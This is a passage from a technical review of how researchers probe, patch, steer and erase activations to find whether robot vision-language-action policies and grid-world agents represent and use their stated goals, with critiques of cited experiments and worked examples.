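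A nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% at best, on 11 × 11 grids, whereas guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%. The probe could approximately locate the goal from the activations. It found 83% to 99% of goal squares but also labeled neighboring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on 15 × 15 grids, where two random squares are about ten steps apart.

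A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But the probe's design may explain much of the gap. A linear probe adds the contributions of the activation and the coordinates, so a given activation raises the score for "goal" by the same amount in every square. This makes the probe badly suited to finding a location, even one that the network encodes linearly. Predicting the goal's coordinates directly from the activation would be a fairer test.

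The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. This drop doesn't show that the model no longer had information about the goal, because the model could still access the map in the prompt and the probes examined only three tokens.

Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the true map, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so the decoded maps may explain some of its mistakes. But over all moves, the true map predicted the agent's choices better (86.9% compared with 82.5%). Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's score above the true map's, but that comparison is biased toward the decoded map because each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as correct.

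Another set of probes was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that no prediction could build on an earlier one. The table shows how often the best probe, which had two layers, predicted all of the first N moves correctly.

| Moves predicted | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) | Random moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 66.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 7.3 | lower than before reasoning | 0.1 |
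| 7 | 3.8 | lower than before reasoning | 0.006 |

Reasoning made it easier to decode the next move but harder to decode longer plans. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the wider environment toward the immediate choice. The model may also have named its next move in its written reasoning, in which case a probe could pick up that text. Probes of other policies have the same problem when the scene reveals what the policy has done.

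The figures for longer plans look impressive mainly because the baseline is so low. An agent that has just moved right often moves right again, so real paths are easier to predict than random sequences. Suppose the first move is equally likely in any direction and each later move repeats the previous one 70% of the time. Always predicting five moves to the right would then succeed in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6.0%, of episodes. The probe's 7.3% on 300 test episodes would not be clearly better. A probe given only the positions of the agent and the goal would be a more informative baseline, because it would show how much of the "plan" follows from knowing where the goal is.

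### Subgoals that nobody stated

If a network never receives the goal, a probe cannot simply read it from the goal's tokens. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visited colored locations in a set order. The training data contained no rewards or descriptions of the task, so a network could identify an agent's current subgoal only from what the agent saw and did.

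In a grid-world version, linear probes on a six-layer transformer put more and more probability on the correct subgoal as the agent moved. They also improved with depth up to about the fourth layer and remained strong after that. Training to predict one action at a time had evidently led the network to represent something that lasts for many actions. (Steering the network toward a chosen subgoal worked best near the middle, so the layers where a goal is readable are not all equally good places to change it.)

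An agent's movements gradually reveal where it is going, so the rise in probe accuracy over time would be expected if the network infers the subgoal, but also if it only records the agent's recent positions. Running the same linear probe on those positions would help separate the two explanations. The best evidence would come from moments when two agents have moved identically so far but the colors ahead of them differ.

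### Looking for goals in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to find goals in a network's weights instead of its activations. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable test. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights. They argue that goals are *multiply realizable*, meaning that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so there is no common signature for a probe to find.

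The experiment is weaker evidence against goal representations than this suggests. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves every output the same. Two networks can therefore have very different raw weights but compute the same function. The product W₂W₁ does not change, and a classifier given this product would have a complete description of the function. Failure on raw weights may show only that they are a poor input format for the classifier.

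Activation probes avoid most of this difficulty because the experimenter normally trains and tests them on a single network, where the arrangement stays fixed. The purpose also differs, because Rajcic and Søgaard wanted to know which task training had built into a network, whereas a probe for a stated goal is meant to identify which of several inputs a trained policy has just received. Multiple realizability is still a problem for a universal goal detector, which would be trained on some networks and applied to others.

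Another of their arguments applies more directly to activation probes. They imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If all the cheese in the data is yellow, a probe trained to detect "looking for cheese" will succeed on this mouse, and the experimenter will mislabel what the probe detects. Offering the mouse white cheese and a yellow sponge would reveal the error.

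## Changing the goal representation inside the network

To test whether the goal information a probe reads from a layer affects behavior, an experimenter has to change the layer's activations and see what the policy does. A goal swap also intervenes, but on the input, so it changes everything the instruction influences at once. Changing the activations in one place, while keeping the instruction and images fixed, shows what that place contributes.

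### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy with goal A. Record its movement and its activations at a chosen layer and set of tokens.
2. Run it with goal B from the same state and record its movement.
3. Run it with goal B again, but overwrite the chosen activations with the ones from goal A. The later layers then compute their outputs from the altered activations.
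4. Measure how far the movement shifts toward the one under goal A.

If the policy generates actions from random noise, all the runs should use the same noise.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) expresses the shift as a share of the full difference between the runs. Let τ_A, τ_B and τ_patch be the predicted paths of the robot's hand in the three runs, each written as a list of positions. Then

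E = (τ_patch − τ_B)·(τ_A − τ_B) / ‖τ_A − τ_B‖².

E is 0 if the patch does not move the path toward the one for goal A, and 1 if the patch moves the path all the way there. For example, suppose we look only at where the hand stops, which is 20 cm left of center under goal B and 20 cm right of center under goal A. If the patched run stops 4 cm right of center, it has covered 24 of the 40 cm, so E is 0.6. E would still be 0.6 if the patch also raised the hand 30 cm above the table, because the formula ignores movement at right angles to the difference between the two original paths. If the policy ignores its goal, those two paths are identical and E is undefined.

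A high E is informative mainly when the patch is made between the network's input and its final output. Copying the instruction's tokens as they enter the network is equivalent to swapping the goal, and copying the last layer's output copies the action itself.

### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single actions to whole episodes. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A in scene A. They then ran the policy in scene B with the instruction for task B, replacing the activations in the same layers with the recorded ones at every time step. The *override rate* is how often the resulting movements were more like those of task A than those of task B, excluding near ties.

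| Model | Episodes | Override rate (%) | Success on task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

The sixth model, ACT, takes no language input and served as a control. The injection had no effect on its actions, so its override rate was 0%.

Counting near ties sharply lowers some of these rates, to 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 39.5% for X-VLA, but leaves π0.5 at 99.6%. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injections into its action expert, which generates movements, and 25.6% for injections into the part of the network that processes images and language.

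For π0.5, the injection replaced layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers, at all 50 action positions. This left very little of the network to adapt the movement to scene B. When the experimenters also reused the starting noise from task A, the policy reproduced task A's action exactly. The 99.6% therefore mostly measures how faithfully the robot replays task A's movement.

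Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical robot arm, using one task with a plush toy and a bowl and another that involved stacking two blocks. Injecting activations from the block task while the instruction named the toy made the arm do the block task in 26 of 26 trials. The reverse injection worked in 18 of 26, and in the other eight the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without an injection, the arm never did the task it wasn't instructed to do in 49 trials. With random activations of the same size, it did so once in 48.

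They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. With the injection, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Without the injection, the arm reached the object in its new position.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace, and that the scene determines which movement it makes. The activations they injected were tied to the recorded position. But a policy that follows its instructions perfectly would give the same result, because its last layers would also contain the movement that suited the original scene. An intervention can therefore control a robot completely by replaying a movement, even if the copied activations contain no goal that the network could reuse in another scene. Such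 a replay also doesn't show that the network lacks a reusable goal representation in its earlier layers.

### Moving the target

The experimenter can move the target after recording the activations and before injecting them, to test whether they encode a reusable goal or replay a movement. The robot should go to the object's new position if the activations represent the requested object, and to its old position if they represent a location or a movement. The injection has to come early enough in the network for later layers to combine it with the current image.

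*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* reports a test of this kind on π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, using 13 pairs of objects that could trade places. For example, the current scene might have an apple on the left and a banana on the right, with the apple as the requested object. In the recorded run, the positions were swapped and the banana was requested, so the arm reaches left in both runs. If a patch copies the requested object from the recorded run, the arm should reach right, where the banana is in the current scene, but if it copies the target's location, the arm should still reach left.

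A patch might also copy the layout of the scene, in which case the arm should look for the apple on the right. Two further comparisons, which change only the instruction or only the layout, distinguish this from copying the requested object:

| What the patch copies | Only the instruction differs | Only the layout differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested object | Switches sides | Stays | Switches sides |
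| Target's location | Switches sides | Switches sides | Stays |
| Layout of the scene | Stays | Switches sides | Switches sides |

In all three models, patching the object's name in early layers could send the arm to the newly requested object where it sat in the current scene. Patching early image tokens affected the arm as expected if those tokens carried the scene's layout. In deeper layers, patching the instruction's tokens affected the arm as expected if they carried the target's location, even when both runs used the same wording. The networks had evidently combined the name with the image to locate the target.

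The action expert can read from many layers of the vision-language part, but only a narrow band of them had much effect. Patching what it read from layer 24 of MolmoBot gave an E of over 0.5, and patching three layers around it gave nearly 0.7. When the instruction and layout both differed so that the target stayed in the same place, patches to these connections never shifted the path by more than 2.2% of the full difference. By this stage the network passes on a location, regardless of which object is there. This fits the replays in Grant and colleagues' experiment, which intervened on π0.5 even closer to its output.

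The patches covered only the first moment of an episode and two possible locations, but a separate experiment suggests that the narrow band of layers matters throughout an episode. A version of MolmoBot trained with only the connections from layers 23 to 25 succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original, which has connections from all 36 layers. After a short period of further training, a version that kept only the connections from layer 24 succeeded in 44.5%, and one that kept only those from layer 12 succeeded in 17.8%.

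### Steering along a direction

While patching replaces a whole vector of activations, *steering* changes the vector along one direction, often the one given by a probe's weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this when they edited task progress.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) steered an agent that pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. They trained probes for several parts of its plan, made the smallest edit that raised a probe's output to a chosen level, and measured how often this changed the agent's actions accordingly. The F1 score summarizes a probe's accuracy, accounting for both missed cases and false alarms.

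| What the probe predicts | F1 (%) | Edits that changed the action accordingly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Next box to reach a target | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next target to receive a box | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but editing along its direction had almost no effect. A low success rate does not prove that the network ignores the property, because the edit changed only one square and the activations for other squares still contained the old plan. Edits that would have made the puzzle unsolvable also tended to fail. Counting an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the success rate for box movement to 82.5%. When the experimenters stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it.

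Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steered a similar agent in 200 levels where it could take a short or a long route. Adding probe directions made it take the long route and solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Adding random directions of similar size did so in about 30% of cases on average, but results varied widely between random sets, so a single random control could have been misleading. In both studies, the edits changed how the agent reached its goal, which was always to put the boxes on the targets.

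An older experiment, reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), did change the destination. The agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. It saw the cheese as part of the maze image and had no separate goal input. Each channel in the network was a grid of activations laid out like the maze, and at one layer, 11 of the 128 channels were active where the cheese was. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the agent toward the corresponding place in the maze. This passes the moved-target test, since the experimenters chose a new destination and the rest of the network found a route to it through the current maze. But the control was only partial, and it was weaker for destinations far from the route to the top right corner.

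Grant and colleagues used steering to restore a missing goal in VLAs. They replaced the instruction with function words, then edited the vision-language part of the network at the instruction's position. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task in this many of 150 episodes:

| Condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Function words | 12 |
| Function words and the task's direction | 113 |
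| Function words and a random direction | 6 |
| Function words and another task's direction | 2 |

Adding one direction at one layer therefore recovered most of the instruction's effect. Other kinds of edit restored the goal in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The experimenters calculated each edit from runs in the same scene, so the results don't show whether the edit represented an object or a place. The scores also cover only the chosen task. The last row would test a goal swap inside the network if the experimenters also recorded whether another task's direction made the robot do that other task.

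### Erasing a direction

Erasure tests whether the network needs a direction. It removes the part of the activations h that lies along the direction p:

h′ = h − (h·p) p/‖p‖².

After a direction p is erased from a layer, a linear probe with weights p can no longer read anything from that layer. When Grant and colleagues erased the directions that predicted π0.5's actions, its episodes failed. This shows that the policy depends on something in those directions, but they predicted movement rather than the goal. As with goal removal, a failure doesn't show what the policy would have done with a different goal.

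Erasing the wrong direction can give a misleading result. In the earlier fork example, a layer encodes the lamp c and the goal g as h = (c, 0.1g). Suppose a follower turns right when the second number is positive. A probe trained on crossed data has all its weight on the second number, so erasing its direction sets that number to 0 and removes only the goal. The probe trained on the original episodes has weights of about (0.74, 1.65), and its output depends mostly on the lamp. Erasing its direction changes the second number from 0.1g to about 0.02g − 0.37c. Its sign now depends only on the lamp, so the follower always turns toward the unlit side. The edit created this behavior, but an experimenter might conclude that the policy had been avoiding the lamp all along.

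### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer and token. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a_A and a_B are the activations under the two goals and M is the output of interest, the estimated effect of copying a_A into the run with goal B is

(a_A − a_B)·∇M(a_B).

Attribution patching is accurate only if M is close to linear between the two activations. It fails for the firm follower from the section on gradients, whose slope is almost zero at both goals. Patching the goal from "left" to "right" raises the probability of turning right from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but attribution patching predicts a rise of only 0.0009.

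*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applied the method to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 time steps from LIBERO-Long. It replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, broader terms, opposite directions or the names of absent objects, or deleted the whole instruction. M was the policy's error in predicting the original demonstration.

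Changing a direction to its opposite, such as "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. The effect peaked at layer 1 in π0.5 and at layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T N1.7. Across all types of change, the effects in π0.5 were mainly in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. In GR00T N1.7 they were mostly in the first ten or so of its 32 layers, though deleting the instruction had the largest effect in the late layers. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns, and the reverse was true of GR00T N1.7. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene affected GR00T N1.7 about as little as using a synonym.

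The estimates for GR00T N1.7 are more trustworthy than those for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi checked the attribution patching estimates for selected layers against exact patching, and the correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. The results differed most for reversed directions in π0.5, where attribution patching gave positive effects and exact patching gave negative ones. The finding that direction words matter most in π0.5 therefore rests on estimates that failed this check.

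Under Wulff and Cangelosi's formula, a score is negative when restoring the original activations reduces the error, as should happen if the component is useful. Some scores in the last layers were negative, which they suggest could instead be *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance. If the reported scores follow the formula, exact patching gave the expected result for reversed directions in π0.5, and attribution patching gave the wrong sign.

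Even exact patching would measure only sensitivity here, because any departure from the old demonstration raises the error, whether or not it helps carry out the new instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore claim only that language influences the action, not that the models interpret the language correctly.

### Activations that no input would produce

Edits can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens with a wide range of methods. The difference may be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But the edit may also produce the expected behavior for the wrong reason, by activating a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs.

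Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an edit pushed a model outside its normal range. Switching the pathways off showed which edits had worked only because of them. In a task about choosing pronouns, two standard measures of how far the edited activations lay from normal ones were worse than chance at identifying these edits, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

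Searching for an edit that works made the problem worse. When an algorithm optimized a direction to produce the desired pronoun, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways, at least for pathways that caused unusual activity in individual units. This is a reason to be cautious about steering, because experimenters often tune an edit's strength until it works, as Taufeeque and colleagues and Mini and colleagues did.

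Liu and Chen had more success with a test that holds each later unit within the range it has in normal runs with the same output. If the edit's effect disappears, the effect depended on out-of-range activity. The test identified misleading edits well when the activity of individual units was unusual, but often failed when only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one type of optimized edit on a grammar task, so the problem may be rare in some networks and common in others.

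The activations that Grant and colleagues injected into π0.5 were also unusual. At layer 16, their average distance from the activations of other tasks was 46.9, compared with 18.0 for ordinary activations. Random directions of the same size were at least as far away, but their override rate over 200 episodes was 45.5%, about chance. So a large disturbance alone is not enough to make the robot perform task A.

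### Redundant pathways

Like occlusion, patching a single component can miss redundant information, but the result of patching also depends on the direction of the copy. Suppose a follower at the fork stores its goal in two units, each of which is 1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and turns right if at least one is positive. Copying one unit from a "right" run into a "left" run makes the agent turn right, so E is 1. Copying it from a "left" run into a "right" run changes nothing, because the other unit is still positive, so E is 0. E is 1 in both directions only if both units are patched.

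Trained networks contain similar redundancy. Grant and colleagues deleted single *features*, components of the activations that they had linked to concepts such as an object or an action. Depending on the model, deleting one made no difference to success in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. In π0.5, patching one connection to the action expert gave an E of at most just over 0.35, while patching three adjacent connections gave over 0.7.

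In the maze network, Mini and colleagues measured how readily the agent went straight to a chosen square, using the average probability of the moves along the way. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. It was higher still when they moved the real cheese, so the network must also have tracked the cheese through pathways they had not found. Copying the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move in 40% of cases. Copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry some information about other things. In many of the 60% of cases where moving the cheese made no difference, the same move may have been right for both locations, or the unedited pathways may have outweighed the edited ones, so these cases are not evidence that the agent ignored the cheese.

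## What several measures say about the same policies

Most experiments so far applied one measure to one set of policies, so when two results disagree, the difference could come from the measures or the policies. Jiang and colleagues applied several measures to the same four policies: two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. World-action models are robot policies that also learn to predict how the camera image will change. Jiang and colleagues ran the behavioral tests on all four policies, but most of the internal tests only on the VLAs.

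### Swapping the target

In each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes, the robot could see and reach the original target and five other objects. The instruction was always "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with only the object's name changed. The two VLAs also received this kind of instruction in six real-world scenes. The experimenters recorded an attempt when the robot committed to approaching an object, and a completion when it finished the task with that object. Figures are in percent.

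| Setting | Policy | Original object: attempted | Original object: completed | New object: attempted | New object: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
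| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 90.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The new instruction affected π0.5, even though this evidence alone might suggest that the policies ignore language. With the new instruction, π0.5 completed only about 80% of its attempts at the original object, compared with 98.2% success across episodes with the original instruction. Someone who scored only the original task would see success fall from 98.2% to 69.5% and might wrongly conclude that the policy was partly following the new instruction.

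### Random nouns and random sentences

Jiang and colleagues also replaced object names with random nouns, or replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence built from a template, such as a statement that one object fell off another. They scored these episodes against the original task. With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded in 92% to 100% of episodes on every suite.

| Suite | π0.5, original | π0.5, random nouns | π0.5, random sentence | GR00T N1.7, random sentence | FastWAM, random sentence | LingBot-VA, random sentence |
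|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 53.2 | 37.4 | 75.2 |
| Object | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 | 52.8 | 87.0 | 49.2 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Long | 92.4 | 94.2 | 78.6 | 59.6 | 47.6 | 79.8 |

On Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, every policy falls close to or below the goal-blind rate of 10% when given random sentences. The drops on Object are more surprising because the scene identifies the task. By themselves, these drops suggest that the policies need the target's name.

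Most of the drop in GR00T N1.7's and LingBot-VA's success under random sentences probably came from the strangeness of the sentences rather than the missing object name. Swapped instructions also omit the right object's name, because they name the wrong one, yet GR00T N1.7 still completed the original task in 90.9% of those trials, compared with 52.8% under random sentences. For LingBot-VA, the figures were 84.4% and 49.2%. For π0.5, the two figures are too close (69.5% and 64.9%) to separate the explanations.

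The random-noun result on Object is weak evidence that names don't matter. The experimenters found object names by matching the instruction against a list of 45 words, which includes "basket" but not "milk" or "ketchup". With that list, five of the suite's ten target names would have stayed in the instruction.

### Readings from inside the network

To see whether the instruction affects the computation of actions, Jiang and colleagues used an *action lens*, which applies the policy's own output layer to its intermediate activations. They recorded one successful LIBERO-Object episode per model, then recomputed the actions at each decision point with a changed instruction and the same images and starting noise. The distance from the original prediction, over d action values, was

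D = ‖â_changed − â_original‖²/d.

Names of absent objects generally changed the predictions least, names of other visible objects changed them more, and random sentences changed them most. This is evidence of goal sensitivity, but D doesn't measure direction, so it doesn't show whether the arm's predicted movement turned toward the new object. The differences also tended to grow over the denoising steps, which is partly expected because each step starts from the previous step's result.

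The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both VLAs, before and after fine-tuning. The data covered 60 combinations of scene and target in LIBERO-Object and 36 in the real world. Each scene appeared with six targets equally often, so a probe given only the scene would have been right about 17% of the time. The probes' input was an average over the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name. Their accuracy therefore shows that the name can be recovered from those tokens, but not that the network has connected it with an object in the image.

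*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter probe on OpenWAM, another world-action model. The probe classified each image patch on an object by whether it belonged to the requested object. Changing the instruction reversed the labels while the image stayed the same, so guessing would give 50%. Averaged over layers and places within them, accuracy was 51.5% in the ordinary model and 77.5% in a version trained to follow instructions. Whether a policy seems to encode its goal can thus depend on where the probe reads.

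Jiang and colleagues also used attention-weighted value norms to estimate how much each type of input contributed to the action tokens. The instruction's share in π0.5 was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In GR00T N1.7, the shares were 18.5% to 23.4%, 13.5% and about 12%, in the same order. These shares don't match the behavioral results, so a small share doesn't show that language hardly matters. Random sentences cut π0.5's success by about a third on both LIBERO-Object and the standard version of RoboTwin, although the instruction's share was about 15 times larger on LIBERO.

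In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. But when Zhang and colleagues averaged over several scenes in π0.5, the name's attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average, compared with 1.0 times for the location of the scene's original task. In their data too, attention showed little preference for the named object when it was BBQ sauce, so the single example may be unrepresentative.

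### From targets to scenes

Fine-tuning changed how π0.5's instruction representations clustered. Jiang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points close together. Before fine-tuning, the points clustered by target. Afterward, they still clustered by target in the first layer, but by scene in the middle layers.

To measure this change, the researchers factorized the activations from before and after fine-tuning into 12 shared components. They then calculated how much of each component's variance the scene explained beyond what the target explained, and the reverse:

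U_scene = R²_both − R²_target, U_target = R²_both − R²_scene.

For example, if the scene alone explains 60% of the variance, the target alone 20% and both together 75%, then U_scene is 55% and U_target is 15%. U_scene rose and U_target fell for all 12 components at every analyzed layer from the second onward.

This is consistent with the probe results. In the earlier example of a layer that encodes the lamp and the goal as (c, 0.1g), the goal accounts for only 1% of the variance, so a plot or factorization of the layer would show mainly the lamp, but a suitable probe can still decode the goal perfectly.

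### Why the readings are compatible

The earlier fork policy, which turns right with probability σ(8g + 12c) for goal g and lamp c, gives a similar combination of results. When the goal and lamp both indicate right, the log-odds of turning right are 20. Changing the goal to left lowers them to 4, but the policy still turns right 98% of the time. The goal is readable and has a large effect on the computation, but when it conflicts with the lamp, the policy almost always follows the lamp.

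Jiang and colleagues report that the small instruction share, the attention pattern and the shift toward scenes accompany their policies' failure, but they don't claim that any of these causes it. Ji and colleagues tested competition directly by editing OpenWAM's activations. For two objects in one scene, they calculated how the difference between the objects' image tokens changed with the instruction, and defined the instruction signal I as half of that change. Adding 32 times I to the requested object's tokens raised success on a set of LIBERO-CF picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%, and raised the share of episodes in which the gripper reached the right object from 7.0% to 80.0%.

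The later layers can evidently act on this signal. But the experimenters supplied the target's location by choosing which image tokens to edit, and such a large edit may have taken the activations outside their normal range. In another experiment, they trained the model to make the requested object linearly readable, without new demonstrations, and success on LIBERO-CF rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. At one layer, the average signal became four times as large while its direction stayed similar, which fits the idea that the signal had been too weak.

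### Blocking the routes to action

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared several measures on π0.5 and OpenVLA. In one experiment, they blocked attention between groups of tokens. An instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens directly, or through image tokens that have attended to it. The table gives π0.5's success rate, in percent, over 200 episodes per suite. The last row repeats Fang and colleagues' results from removing the instruction from the input.

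| What was blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Action tokens reading text | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Exchange between image and text tokens | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Both | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |
| Instruction dropped at the input | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

Blocking both routes, which removes the goal inside the network, gives results within about two points of dropping the goal at the input on three of the four suites.

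Blocking a single route is harder to interpret. On Long, blocking only the exchange reduced success to zero, but stopping the action tokens from reading text as well brought it back to 71.5%. An instruction that had not mixed with the image therefore did more harm than no instruction. The fall to 39.0% in the second row came mostly from blocking formatting tokens, since blocking only the instruction's own words left success at 86.0%.

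These results help explain why the attention share is a poor measure of the instruction's importance. The share counts what action tokens take directly from instruction tokens, but π0.5 doesn't need that direct path on Goal. The instruction selects the task through the image tokens, and the calculation counts their contribution as coming from the image.

The same intervention can mean something different in another architecture. In OpenVLA, image tokens come before the text and so cannot attend to it. Blocking the action tokens from attending to the text reduced success to zero on every suite. Missing information about the goal cannot explain the failure on Object, where the image identifies the task.

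Shi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning reorganized π0.5's text representations more than its visual ones, which fits the shift Jiang and colleagues observed. Shi and colleagues measured the similarity between sets of activations and did not include a baseline with random features.

All of these blocking experiments used the original tasks. Zhang and colleagues made similar cuts in π0.5 after moving the requested object, and counted how often the gripper first closed on it, excluding cases that a learned movement could explain. The count was 29 of 200 episodes without a cut, 0 with the image route cut, 64 with the direct route cut and 4 with both cut. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded with the direct route cut. The direct route looks harmless in familiar scenes because the object is where it was in training, but it sends the arm to the wrong place when the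 object has been moved.

The studies differ on where π0.5 goes by default. When Zhang and colleagues requested a different object in an unchanged scene, π0.5 went to that object's training location in 157 of 200 episodes and to the original target's location in 36. Jiang and colleagues found that it usually went to the original target. LIBERO-Object places each task's target at one of two fixed positions, so these two locations are the same for many pairs of objects. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs for which they differ. That choice cannot fully explain the different results, because π0.5 went to neither the requested object nor the original target in only 0.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials. The checkpoints may also have differed.

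### The four fork policies under each measure

The fork policies have known rules, so we can work out the result each measure would give. The table assumes that the goal is independent of the lamp, both goals are equally common and the room is unfamiliar. Only the familiar-only follower behaves differently in an unfamiliar room than in a familiar one, because it always turns left there. For removal, the table also assumes that every policy still takes one of the branches without its goal. T is the effect of the stated goal on how often the policy pursues it, as defined for the goal swap, and "open" means that the policy's rule does not determine the result.

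| Measure | Follower | Lamp-follower | Opposite policy | Familiar-only follower | Policies it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | Lamp-follower and familiar-only |
| Change in success after removal (points) | −50 | 0 | +50 | 0 | Lamp-follower and familiar-only |
| Following rate after a swap (%) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Lamp-follower and opposite |
| T (points) | +100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | Lamp-follower and familiar-only |
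| Turns the other way when the light moves (%) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | All except the lamp-follower |
| Action-goal information (bits) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Follower and opposite; lamp-follower and familiar-only |
| Size of attribution to the goal, other goal as baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Follower and opposite; lamp-follower and familiar-only |
| Late-layer probe finds the goal | Yes | Open | Yes | Open | Possibly all four |
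| Patching effect E, all goal pathways | 1 | Undefined | 1 | Undefined | Follower and opposite; lamp-follower and familiar-only |

No single row distinguishes all four policies, but T and the moving light together do. Like T, the attribution would distinguish the follower from the opposite policy if its sign were kept. A successful probe is consistent with all four policies. A failed probe would be evidence against the follower and the opposite policy if the probe could detect the goal in whatever form the layer held it.

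The removal row adds no information beyond the success row, because every policy in this test succeeds 50% of the time without a goal. The change when the goal is removed therefore depends only on the ordinary success rate.

### An order of testing

The first test should establish that the policy can reach the goal, because if it can't, its failure to follow the goal is weak evidence that it ignores the goal. *Language2Drive* (2026) raises the same issue for VLAs that drive cars, since they may distinguish two requests but be unable to carry out one of them. One way to check for this ability is to remove the original target from the scene, as Fang and colleagues did in CF-Focused.

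Goal removal comes next because it needs no new tasks. If the success rate stays high, the policy can perform the task from the scene alone, and ordinary scores are weak evidence of whether it uses the instruction. If the success rate falls below the goal-blind rate, as π0's did on LIBERO-Goal, the blank instruction has probably disrupted the policy.

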